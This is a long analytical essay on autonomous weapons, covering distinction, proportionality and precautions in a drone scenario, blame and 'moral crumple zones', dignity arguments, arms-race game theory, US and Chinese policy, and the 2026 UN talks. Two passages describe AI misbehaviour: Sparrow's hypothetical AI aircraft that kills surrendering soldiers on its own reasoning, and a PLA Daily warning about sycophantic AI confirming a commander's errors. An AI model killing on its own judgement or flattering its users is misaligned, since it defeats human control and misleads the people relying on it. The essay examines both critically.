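Suppose a commander sends eight armed drones over an industrial estate where the enemy has hidden twelve tanks. He activates them at 2:00 p.m. for 30 minutes and allows them to attack anything their software recognises as that type of tank. Surveillance shows that the civilians left days ago. At 2:12 three buses arrive, full of families fleeing a battle elsewhere, and one parks beside a tank.

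The commander's judgement about distinction still holds. A tank is a military objective by its nature, so it remains a lawful target regardless of who parks next to it. His judgement would have become unreliable if he had told the drones to attack pick-up trucks because the enemy was using them to carry troops. Such a truck is a lawful target only while it serves that purpose. If a family takes it over at 2:10, it becomes a civilian vehicle again, but it looks the same from the air.

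People change status even faster. If a tank's crew climb out with their hands up, the law protects them from that moment. Engineers can't list every way of surrendering, and even a white flag is ambiguous, since some states read it as surrender and others as a request to talk. A sensor may not distinguish a man laying down his rifle from one about to raise it. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, and to limit the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

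Proportionality fails differently, because the tank is the same but its surroundings have changed. At 2:00 the commander expected no civilian deaths, but at 2:12 an attack on that tank might kill 40 people. The value of destroying it can also change within minutes. A tank about to break through a thin defensive line matters more than one that has run out of fuel. Software might count the people nearby, but the law has no formula for weighing their lives against the value of destroying the tank.

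The commander could make part of the judgement beforehand by programming the drones to hold fire if they detect a bus or a person within 100 metres. That would save the families if the sensors recognised the bus.

Whether he broke the law by leaving out such a rule depends on what he could have foreseen. If refugees had used that road every afternoon, he should have taken them into account at 2:00, and the activation was probably unlawful. If nobody could have expected them, it was probably lawful, and it might be that no one committed a crime in killing them. The same is true of an artillery officer whose shell is already in the air when a bus turns the corner, though the shell flies for perhaps 40 seconds and the drones search for 30 minutes.

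The duty to take precautions continues after activation, and orders given in advance do not satisfy it on their own. An officer who sees the buses on video at 2:12 must recall the drones if he can. If jamming has cut the link, the question is whether the commander should have chosen a weapon that someone could still recall, or one that would shut itself down.

A faster attack leaves less time for the commander's judgement to go out of date, but also less time to cancel. If civilians arrive at random, once every two hours on average, there is a 22% chance that some will arrive during a 30-minute search. If the drones find and hit their targets within one minute, the chance is below 1%. But suppose the officer needs 20 seconds to recall the drones. If they strike two minutes apart, at most one more will hit after the buses appear, but if all eight strike within ten seconds, he will stop none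 of them. A very fast attack is therefore easier to justify over an empty estate than in a busy town.

The ICRC adds that a weapon's speed doesn't excuse a commander from taking precautions. If it is feasible to use a slower weapon that a person could stop, the law may require the commander to use it. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article on a military-education website, goes further, suggesting that armed forces may need to design autonomous systems to run "at human speed". Supporters of hyperwar recommend the opposite. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A commander attacking parked tanks can usually use a slower weapon, but no slower defence would work for a captain facing twelve missiles.

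To make the advance judgement, the commander must also be able to predict how the weapon will behave. The ICRC thinks that a weapon that keeps learning after activation, or a swarm whose members combine in unforeseen ways, would probably be indiscriminate by nature and therefore illegal everywhere. This goes too far if careful tests have measured how often the swarm hits the wrong target in similar conditions, since artillery officers also rely on probabilities. The ICRC's view is convincing for weapons that can change after testing, because the measured error rate may no longer apply.

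Opponents of a ban prefer to regulate each use. Wood (2025) argues that the principle of distinction limits how commanders use weapons and can't support a blanket ban. The Blaze's opinion column *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (2026) proposes using the three settings that American air-defence crews already know. Under "weapons hold", a unit fires only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire at targets it has positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", at anything it has not identified as friendly. The column would allow the looser settings for ships in the Taiwan Strait but require "hold" in central Tehran. In the example, the commander would have started at "tight" and switched to "hold" at 2:12. This works only if the order reaches the drones in time.

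A US Army War College monograph by Deveraux (2026) likewise urges the Pentagon to define human judgement across the whole engagement rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activation. This is sensible because most of the useful thinking about the estate happens before 2:00. But the commander could not have learned from any amount of planning that the buses were coming.

American policy may be moving away from even this standard. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo on AI in January 2026 apparently removed the requirement. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a ban and is unsure of the memo's effect. Whatever its effect, the memo could not release American commanders from the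 law of war.

### Who is to blame?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument that autonomous weapons are wrong even if they work well. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has not malfunctioned; it knows that they want to surrender and has a reason for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A person who did this would be tried for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

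The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets. And if it learns from experience, it may do things they couldn't predict or control. Blaming the programmers would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander ordered the mission, but if the machine really chose its own targets, he didn't control that choice either. No one can punish the machine, because punishment requires a being that can suffer. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but can't be held responsible for what they do.

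He concludes that nobody can fairly be blamed for an act that nobody could foresee or control. He also thinks a war is just only if someone can answer for each death, because otherwise "we treat our enemy like vermin". Deploying such a weapon would therefore be wrong.

The argument is weaker against today's weapons than its fame suggests. Sparrow accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 raised no new problem of blame, because an officer who fires long-range artillery also accepts that some shells will miss. The eight drones over the estate are closer to artillery than to his imaginary bomber. They match shapes to a stored profile, so hitting a bus carrying families would be an error rather than a decision to kill them.

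The usual reply is that the commander is responsible for activating the weapon, even if he didn't choose each target. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* argues that the military chain of command solves the problem because it already divides responsibility among many people. Other philosophers suggest that a senior officer could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that the law has long dealt with people who act through others, and has doctrines that could cover machines.

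This reply is strong when the risk is known. Suppose tests show that one attack in 50 hits the wrong vehicle, and a commander authorises 100 attacks. He can expect about two mistakes, even if he can't tell which attacks will go wrong, and he can fairly answer for accepting them. The reply is weaker when he couldn't have known the risk. If the manufacturer gave him false test results, for example, the manufacturer deserves the blame. Real gaps in responsibility remain where everyone took reasonable care and the machine still did something nobody had predicted from the tests. Such gaps exist with other weapons too, but they could become common if armies field machines that nobody fully understands.

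### The supervisor as a crumple zone

Insisting that a person is always responsible creates a different injustice if the army blames the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A nearby operator with little control takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the machine and of the people who built it.

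One of Madeleine Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve opened to release pressure and then jammed, so cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, wrongly concluded there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored recurring trouble with the pipes and engineers had designed a control room that hid the problem.

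The Patriot shooting of the F-18 has the same pattern. The board of inquiry wanted to reprimand the tactical director, but the people who had combined an automatic mode with an improvised system of approval had more control over the outcome. Elish argues that blame in such cases tends to stop with the operators. She doesn't claim that operators make no mistakes, and neither the tactical director nor the workers at Three Mile Island were blameless.

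Moving people from approval to supervision could make this worse. A sergeant who watches 100 drones and has two seconds to veto each attack is formally responsible for deaths he had almost no chance of preventing. Sparrow noted in 2007 that keeping a human in the loop might not help either, since a pilot who relies on an AI to label aircraft as hostile may only repeat its mistake.

Elish's argument is compatible with the reply that commanders should answer for activating weapons, but it shows that blame should fall on the people who had control. The general who gave the sergeant 100 drones could have given him ten, and the officials who bought the system could have demanded a longer delay before each attack. A fair inquiry would start with the general and the officials, and would blame the sergeant only if he had ignored a warning he had time to act on.

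### Does a machine insult the people it kills?

Some critics would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons could perfectly distinguish combatants from civilians and a named general answered for every shot. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, makes an argument from dignity in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). He holds that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life", which Leonard Kahn (2022) quotes as an admirably clear statement of the case for a ban. On this view, killing a person is so serious that a human must at least consider whether to do it, and a machine can't understand what a life is worth. Human Rights Watch adds that a machine reduces its victims to data points.

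Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, made the argument in terms of rights. He was troubled by computers determining whom to attack and when to release force (Heyns 2017). But his strongest phrase, that such force is an "affront to human dignity", was about police work, according to a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog. The setting matters because a police officer may generally shoot someone only for what that person is doing, while a soldier at war may lawfully shoot a sleeping enemy without considering what he has done.

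Critics of this argument object that weapons have long killed without deliberation. A gunner who fires at map coordinates 20 kilometres away never considers the individuals there, and a mine explodes under whoever steps on it. Heller (2023), a specialist in international law, also thinks the argument relies on an imaginary soldier who sees accurately and thinks rationally. In his view, opponents of autonomous weapons treat a machine as if it "decided" to kill the way a person does, then complain that it decides badly.

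Supporters of the dignity argument can accept the comparison with mines. Sparrow does, arguing that people who lay mines show contempt for life because nobody takes responsibility for who dies. Most countries banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, though mainly because they kill civilians for years after a war. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) answers Heller that the objection is to removing a person from a role that had rested on human judgement, which doesn't require believing that a machine decides like a person.

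The comparison with artillery is harder to answer. A gunner doesn't think about each victim, but someone has chosen to fire at that place and time for a reason. The commander of the eight drones chose a place, a half-hour and a type of tank, so he exercised much of the same judgement, only less precisely. The dignity argument is therefore stronger against a machine that selects people to kill by their faces or behaviour than against one that recognises tanks. It still applies to tanks, because they have crews, and under the distinction between targeting people and targeting objects, a machine may kill the crew as long as it is looking for their vehicle.

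Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, notes that several philosophers have criticised relying on dignity in this debate. One reason for caution is that the argument could lead to more deaths. If machines killed half as many civilians as soldiers did, a ban based on dignity would have to be justified to the families of civilians whom soldiers killed by mistake. Many of those families would probably care more about their relatives' survival than about whether a person had deliberated before the attack.

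### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has made the best-known moral case for autonomous weapons. He argues that robots could eventually obey the law of war better than people do. A frightened soldier may shoot at a shape in a doorway because he could die if he waits. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so its makers can program it to hold fire until it has identified the target, even if the enemy destroys it first. It also can't act out of revenge. Arkin thinks robots need only obey the law better than the soldiers they replace, even if they still make mistakes.

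David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, makes a similar case in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. He believes that responsible design and experienced operators could make the use of force more ethical, and that a ban would be counterproductive. Remote control doesn't remove the human weaknesses that worry Arkin. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) point out in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* that drone pilots far from the battlefield still suffer fatigue, distress and overload, which slow them down and lead to mistakes.

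Arkin's argument is hard to reconcile with the argument for speed. His robot is safer because it can risk waiting, while the battlefield singularity supposedly requires machines that don't wait. An army can't claim the full benefit of both caution and speed from the same machine.

Lack of emotion isn't always a virtue either. *Crimes of Dispassion* notes that organised, systematic violence was a feature of colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide, so cruelty doesn't depend on anger. A soldier who feels pity may refuse an order to shoot prisoners, whereas a robot instructed to shoot them would do so.

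Another moral reason for autonomy is a government's duty not to send its troops into danger that machines could face instead. This duty matters a great deal in Ukraine, where evacuating a wounded soldier now takes 24 to 72 hours, according to The Cipher Brief's essay on the war. Doctors aim for one hour. An American volunteer said a friend had lost a leg to a shrapnel wound that should have been easy to treat. But remote control usually satisfies this duty while leaving the decision to a person, and the duty doesn't permit a government to shift the danger to civilians.

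Experiments could test Arkin's central claim, but there is almost no direct evidence for or against it. A fair test would give soldiers and machines the same scenes, containing both fighters and civilians. It would count the fighters they missed as well as the civilians they attacked, because counting only attacks on civilians would favour a machine that never fires.

The available figures don't show whether machines would make fewer mistakes than people. By one estimate, misidentification by people caused nearly half of the civilian casualties in the Afghan war. The estimate presumably covers only casualties caused by American and allied forces, since people who bomb markets do so deliberately. It shows that human judgement is poor, but not whether machines would do better. Patriot's record in 2003 doesn't help, because nobody knows how people would have done without Patriot. The experiments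 on automation bias measured how people respond to a machine's advice, not whether the machine would do better alone.

Machines with a lower error rate could still hit more civilians, because faster weapons can make more attacks. If soldiers attack 100 vehicles and are wrong about 5% of them, they hit five civilian vehicles. If machines are wrong about only 2% but attack 1,000 vehicles in the same period, they hit 20. Using the machines would be better only if the extra attacks shortened the war or replaced attacks that would have killed more people.

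### A mistaken shooting in Afghanistan

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) is an unusual defence of human judgement because it begins with the author's own mistake. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, in eastern Afghanistan. They had been fighting for 20 hours, had taken casualties and had climbed from 7,000 feet to 10,000. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it.

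Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

He concludes that a machine should help with such decisions but never make them, though he accepts autonomous weapons in uncluttered places such as the open ocean or high altitude. He argues that soldiers in close ground combat have to infer what people intend. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and he says software that compares pixels with learned patterns doesn't understand the difference.

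The shooting is poor evidence for this. Ramos had experienced men, good equipment and several sources that agreed, and his judgement still failed. The agreement may have contributed to the mistake. If three sources are each wrong one time in ten and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together once in 1,000 times. But men who have just heard that the enemy is closing in are more likely to see an enemy. If all three reports rest on the same false belief, they could all be wrong one time in ten, and asking another soldier who shares the belief would not make the error less likely.

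Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. That would have required information he lacked, such as the exact position of every Ranger. With the same inputs, the software would probably have produced the same assessment as his, and a machine with permission to fire would have fired.

Human judgement clearly added accountability. Ramos knew that he had made the decision, said so at once, and could explain years later why he had believed what he did. Sparrow thinks an army owes this accountability to the people it shoots, but it did not protect the two Rangers. Human judgement can also add doubt when someone notices that a report doesn't make sense, as Petrov did with the report of five missiles. But Petrov was at a desk, while Ramos was 20 hours into a battle. The case for keeping a person in the decision is much stronger if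 that person is rested, has an independent source of information and has time to use it.

### When only a machine is fast enough

The legal principle of military necessity permits the force that a legitimate military aim requires, within the law's other rules. Some supporters of autonomy would reply that the objections above don't matter if a person is too slow, but necessity doesn't allow an army to ignore those rules whenever they are inconvenient. Asaro even counts necessity among the principles that implicitly require human judgement, since someone has to decide what the aim is worth. Urgency still matters legally because it affects which precautions are feasible.

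The case for removing the person is strongest in missile defence. A missile is a military objective by nature and has nobody aboard, so it can't surrender and the dignity argument doesn't apply to it. If nobody can approve a shot in the six seconds available, approval isn't feasible, and requiring it would mean letting the crew die. The danger is to other people, such as the passengers of an airliner or the pilot of a friendly jet that the system mistakes for a missile. The captain can reduce much of that danger before activating the system by checking the airspace and limiting what the system may engage. An automatic mode is harder to justify if airliners cross the area every few minutes.

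Crewed aircraft fall in between. They are military objectives and can move almost as fast as some missiles, but they may be hard to identify, and shooting one down kills people. If an Aegis captain requires approval only for shots at aircraft, his rule roughly matches the moral difference between the targets. He might reasonably drop that requirement during a mass attack, when keeping it would probably mean losing his ship.

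Necessity rarely justifies removing the person from the decision when the targets are people on foot. A man walking at 1.5 metres a second needs more than three minutes to cover 300 metres, and one running at five metres a second needs a minute, so the officer usually has time to look. The hardest exception is a gunman who is already shooting. Suppose a robot can locate him by sound and return fire in one second, while a soldier needs five. Those four seconds could save lives. But the robot could aim the gun and leave the soldier to pull the trigger. That might take one more second, and it would let the soldier notice if the gunman was standing in front of a family or had just thrown down his rifle.

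An army can also create the necessity itself. If it gives one operator 100 drones to control, he won't have time to approve each attack, and the commander can truthfully say so. The ICRC's rule about precautions suggests that the commander must also show that no feasible choice of weapons, staff or timing would have left a person enough time. At the industrial estate, he could have waited for a second operator because the tanks were parked.

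## Does competition force every military to follow, and can rules prevent it?

As US deputy secretary of defense, Robert Work asked how the country should respond if its rivals gave combat decisions to machines that decided badly but faster than people. A government that left these decisions to its officers might lose to an enemy with worse judgement. If it copied the enemy, both sides would rely on machines that neither would have chosen on its own.

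### The race as a game

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this pressure is irresistible. Suppose Blue and Red must each decide whether to keep humans in real-time combat decisions or remove them. The numbers in the table are illustrative. Higher numbers are better, and Blue's comes first.

| | Red keeps humans | Red removes humans |
|---|---|---|
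| Blue keeps humans | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Blue removes humans | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Red keeps humans, Blue gets 3 by keeping them too and 4 by removing them. If Red removes them, Blue gets 1 by keeping its own and 2 by removing them. Blue therefore does better by removing humans whatever Red does, and Red faces the same choice. Both remove them and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise doesn't solve it, because each side gains by breaking the promise even if it trusts the other to keep it.

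Accidents can change the game. Suppose a country that removed humans while its rival kept them would shoot down so many of its own aircraft, or start so many unwanted fights, that its payoff would fall from 4 to 2. Blue would then keep humans if Red did, since 3 is better than 2, but would still remove them if Red did, since 2 is better than 1. Each side does best by matching the other, so keeping humans is stable as long as each trusts the other to do the same.

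The model also shows how much trust this takes. Let *q* be Blue's estimate of the chance that Red keeps humans. Keeping them brings Blue 3*q* + (1 − *q*) on average, while removing them brings 2 either way, so Blue should keep them if *q* is above one half. If a country that removes humans alone gets *x* instead of 2, Blue should keep them if

*q* > 1 / (4 − *x*).

When *x* is 2.5, Blue has a reason to keep them only if it is more than two-thirds sure of Red. When *x* is 3 or more, Blue has no reason to keep them, however much it trusts Red.

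Horowitz gave Schneider a reason to expect accidents to matter. He argued that the armed forces want weapons to work more than anyone else does, because the lives of commanders and operators depend on them. That incentive is strongest for preventing mistakes that kill an army's own soldiers. A machine that misidentifies enemy civilians as fighters may do its owner little military harm, so this kind of accident restrains only governments that care about it or expect others to punish them for it.

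If the machines decide badly, which is Work's condition, the side that keeps its officers could also do better. Suppose Red's machines waste most of their missiles on decoys, so that Blue gets 2.5 instead of 1 when it keeps its officers and Red doesn't. If removing its officers gets Blue only 2 whatever Red does, Blue should now keep them in both cases. Its best response to machines that are fast but decide badly may then be to buy more decoys.

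The table also combines many separate choices into one. Blue can automate its ships' missile defences and still have an officer approve every strike on land. Guns that shoot down incoming missiles do Red no harm unless Red attacks, so both sides can have them without either being worse off. Crews can also leave an automatic mode switched off, so competition may push every navy to acquire one while people still make most of its decisions.

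Exercises could show which game the armed forces are playing in each kind of combat. The same force would fight many times, with and without officers approving attacks. Its opponent would use decoys and jamming, and friendly and civilian traffic would pass through the area. If the force still did better without officers' approval after the organisers counted its accidents, the situation would resemble the prisoner's dilemma. If the accidents cancelled the gain from speed, trust could keep humans involved. Evidence about the rival's real plans would then matter too, because it would help each side estimate *q*.

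Past decisions suggest that accidents restrain armed forces. The United States withdrew the Patriot batteries' authority to fire after they shot down two friendly aircraft, and it never fielded the LOCAAS flying weapon, although no treaty forbade it. But the country was not losing to a faster enemy at the time, so these cases don't show what it would do if it were.

### What American policy requires

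US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The word "appropriate" sets no fixed minimum. Both an officer who approves each shot and an Aegis captain who approves the firing rules months earlier exercise judgment.

Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. The directive exempts some defensive weapons from this extra review. To qualify, a weapon must have a human supervisor, fire at objects rather than people, and protect crewed vehicles, ships or bases against attacks that are time-critical or overwhelming in number. The United States has therefore accepted the argument from speed for missile defence since 2012, but not for attacks in general.

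Many people expect the directive to do more than it was meant to. Horowitz, whose office rewrote it, told Schneider that it governs how the Pentagon develops and fields these weapons. Separate guidance, which military lawyers write to reflect the law of war, governs whether a person takes a substantive part in a decision to use force. A weaker directive would make autonomous weapons easier to buy but would not by itself change the rules for firing them.

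The directive's future is uncertain. In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The memorandum also requires an updated directive on autonomous weapons and the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). It replaces an earlier national security memorandum on AI and calls for systems that are reliable, steerable and controllable (Edwards, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, 2026).

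The Pentagon's 90-day deadline to update its policy passed in early September. No replacement appears to be public, so the 2023 text may still apply. Press reports in June described the requirement for human judgement as current policy, which counts against Human Rights Watch's suspicion that a Pentagon memo had removed it in January.

### The new targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures American forces use to choose what to attack. The document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg obtained it and described it in an article that NDTV carried that June. A new chapter on the future describes an expected move from systems in which a person starts each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI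 "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

That sentence makes Work's worry part of official doctrine. It is still a forecast, qualified by "may", and other passages support keeping humans involved. The document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines to address them, but doesn't supply any. An appendix on the history of automated targeting tools adds that automation can't replace human thinking.

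When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two positions are compatible if the official was describing the present and the doctrine describes the future. But the official's claim is narrower than it sounds, because it doesn't define "critical" and it covers "AI technologies", which may leave out the older, simpler software that already lets a Phalanx gun choose an incoming missile and fire at it.

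Senior officers have also described the change as conditional. According to AP, Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, can imagine a future in which AI determines what to hit, but he said people must first be confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend". Facing a faster enemy doesn't meet that condition, because it doesn't make the AI more reliable.

The Pentagon is also reorganising. In April 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that the armed forces would soon have a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. A sub-unified command sits under one of the 11 combatant commands that run American operations. Peniston (2026) reports in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* that by 30 September the plan was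 to make it the twelfth combatant command. A separate command can win money and attention for its specialty, but creating one doesn't determine who approves an attack. Its commander could run a large force of remotely piloted drones and keep a person in every decision.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, whose Claude model the Pentagon used in the Iran war, asked for a contract that ruled out using its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Hegseth insisted that the company accept any use the Pentagon considered lawful. President Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude. Hegseth tried to label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that foreign adversaries might use to sabotage American systems, and Anthropic sued.

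Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the company wanted people to make the final decision to use force. Horowitz told Schneider that this was "very reasonable", because large language models are poorly suited to controlling autonomous weapons. He added that the Pentagon was neither using them this way nor discussing it, so he considered the quarrel needless. He also criticised the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" because nobody knows what it covers, and it could mean a humanoid soldier, a Harpy or a Phalanx gun.

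If he is right, the two sides were fighting over who gets to set the limits. The Pentagon can argue that a democratic government should decide how its armed forces use lawful tools, and that the military can't depend on a supplier that may object in the middle of a war. A company can reply that it knows its product's faults better than the customer does, and that nobody should force it to sell for a use it thinks unsafe.

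Companies face a similar race. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic lost a $200 million contract, while its competitor OpenAI had rewritten a ban on military use to permit "national security" work. One company's refusal restrains the government only if rival products are much worse or the other companies refuse too.

### What China says, and what it buys

Chinese official statements give little support to the claim that Beijing has decided to remove people from combat decisions. In an article published on New Year's Eve 2024, PLA Daily, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, described AI as a tool that can't replace human commanders because it can't reflect on its actions or take responsibility for them. According to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps*, the article favoured having humans plan and AI execute, with commanders making the final decisions.

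The formula "humans plan and AI executes" could describe an officer who approves each target before a drone flies to it, or one who orders a swarm to clear a valley and lets it choose what to destroy. The second arrangement is close to what Chen Hanghui's 2016 article led foreigners to expect.

In June 2026 PLA Daily warned about a different danger, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. As Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, the newspaper called this a "severe threat" that could lead commanders to miscalculate and could cause losses and collateral damage. If a general believed the enemy would attack from the north and asked his software to assess the evidence, a sycophantic program would find reasons to agree. The general would become more confident without learning anything. Keeping a commander in charge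 doesn't solve this problem, because the software repeats his own mistakes to him.

Purchases are better evidence of what the PLA wants than newspaper articles, which may reflect official policy, an internal debate or a message for foreign readers. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, have studied thousands of PLA requests for bids and 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. *China's AI Arsenal*, by three of the center's analysts (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026), describes a rapid push to bring AI into the Chinese armed forces.

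Such records can show what the PLA asked for and which suppliers it chose, but not whether the equipment works under jamming or whether a person approves its attacks. Software bought for target recognition could be used in a decision-support system, a homing munition or an autonomous weapon. Outsiders would need to see the equipment in use, or the orders that govern it, to learn which.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supports a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons "when the conditions are mature". The ministry doesn't specify the conditions, so China can support a treaty in principle and oppose starting one in any particular year. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, calls this a calculated ambiguity.

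### The Shenzhen understanding

On 19 November 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account was vaguer. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

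The understanding is a real step because it extends the idea behind the 2024 nuclear statement to conventional war. But neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even if both sides kept their word, they could still do most of what supporters of hyperwar want.

| Assurance | What it could still allow |
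|---|---|
| A human is in the loop for "critical operational decisions" (Pentagon) | Automatic attacks that the Pentagon does not count as critical |
| Humans plan and AI executes (PLA Daily) | Machines that choose targets within a commander's plan |
| No "major military operation" starts without a human (Bessent) | An operation that a person starts and machines then fight |

### The Geneva conference

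Most governments want firmer rules. The main forum for negotiating them is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. It works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. In 2023 its members told a group of government experts to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). That wording let countries work on the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding.

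The GGE on LAWS made some progress. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode seems to fit, but a Ukrainian drone that follows a car its pilot has selected probably does not. Because the description covers weapons that navies have relied on for decades, negotiators generally discuss banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the others.

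The group disagreed over how to describe human control. Australia, Brazil, Germany, Britain and others supported "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and Austria and Belgium wanted to add "meaningful". The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the phrase, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Russia called it subjective, and the United States said it was new and that the law of war did not require it.

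The objection to vagueness is fair, since "context-appropriate" could mean almost anything. But the American directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" is no more exact. They differ in practice because the Pentagon interprets its own directive, whereas other governments could use a treaty's wording to criticise the Pentagon.

According to a United Nations transcript, the experts' chair told a later meeting that they had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down" in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). In August, the ICRC (2026) had praised the draft's definition as workable and warned governments not to weaken it.

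Support for negotiations then grew at the United Nations in New York. On 29 October, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, voted 163 to five for a resolution calling for talks on rules for autonomous weapons. A similar resolution had won 156 votes a year earlier, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against the new resolution, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among nine states that abstained, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

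The count overstates the pressure on the countries that matter most in an arms race, because many of the 163 have no such weapons and would give up little. Some of the 163 could build them, though, and that same month France and 49 other countries declared human control of the use of force an urgent matter.

The parties to the convention met in Geneva from 16 November. They had very different plans before them:

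- Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules that would limit machines' ability to kill without human control.
- Human Rights Watch and other campaigners wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol within one year.
- The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to an agreement that would not be binding.

The talks ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 it is to recommend a legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the mandate refers to developing an instrument because some delegations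 had objected to the word "negotiate".

The United States and Russia opposed a commitment to binding rules, and Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) also names Israel. Campaigners mainly blamed Russia, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. A dispute over procedure also kept the conference from one of its main jobs, reviewing how countries had carried out the existing convention.

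Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Moving from "elements of an instrument" to developing the instrument itself is progress, and the great powers didn't block it. But a country that wants no binding rules can spend two years negotiating the text and then refuse to make it binding. The weapons may also look very different by then, since AI guidance spread quickly in Ukraine during 2026.

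### A treaty without the great powers

Supporters of a ban don't have to wait for consensus. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points to Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. The UN General Assembly could also start talks by a vote. Either route would probably produce stronger rules that the United States and Russia would refuse to sign.

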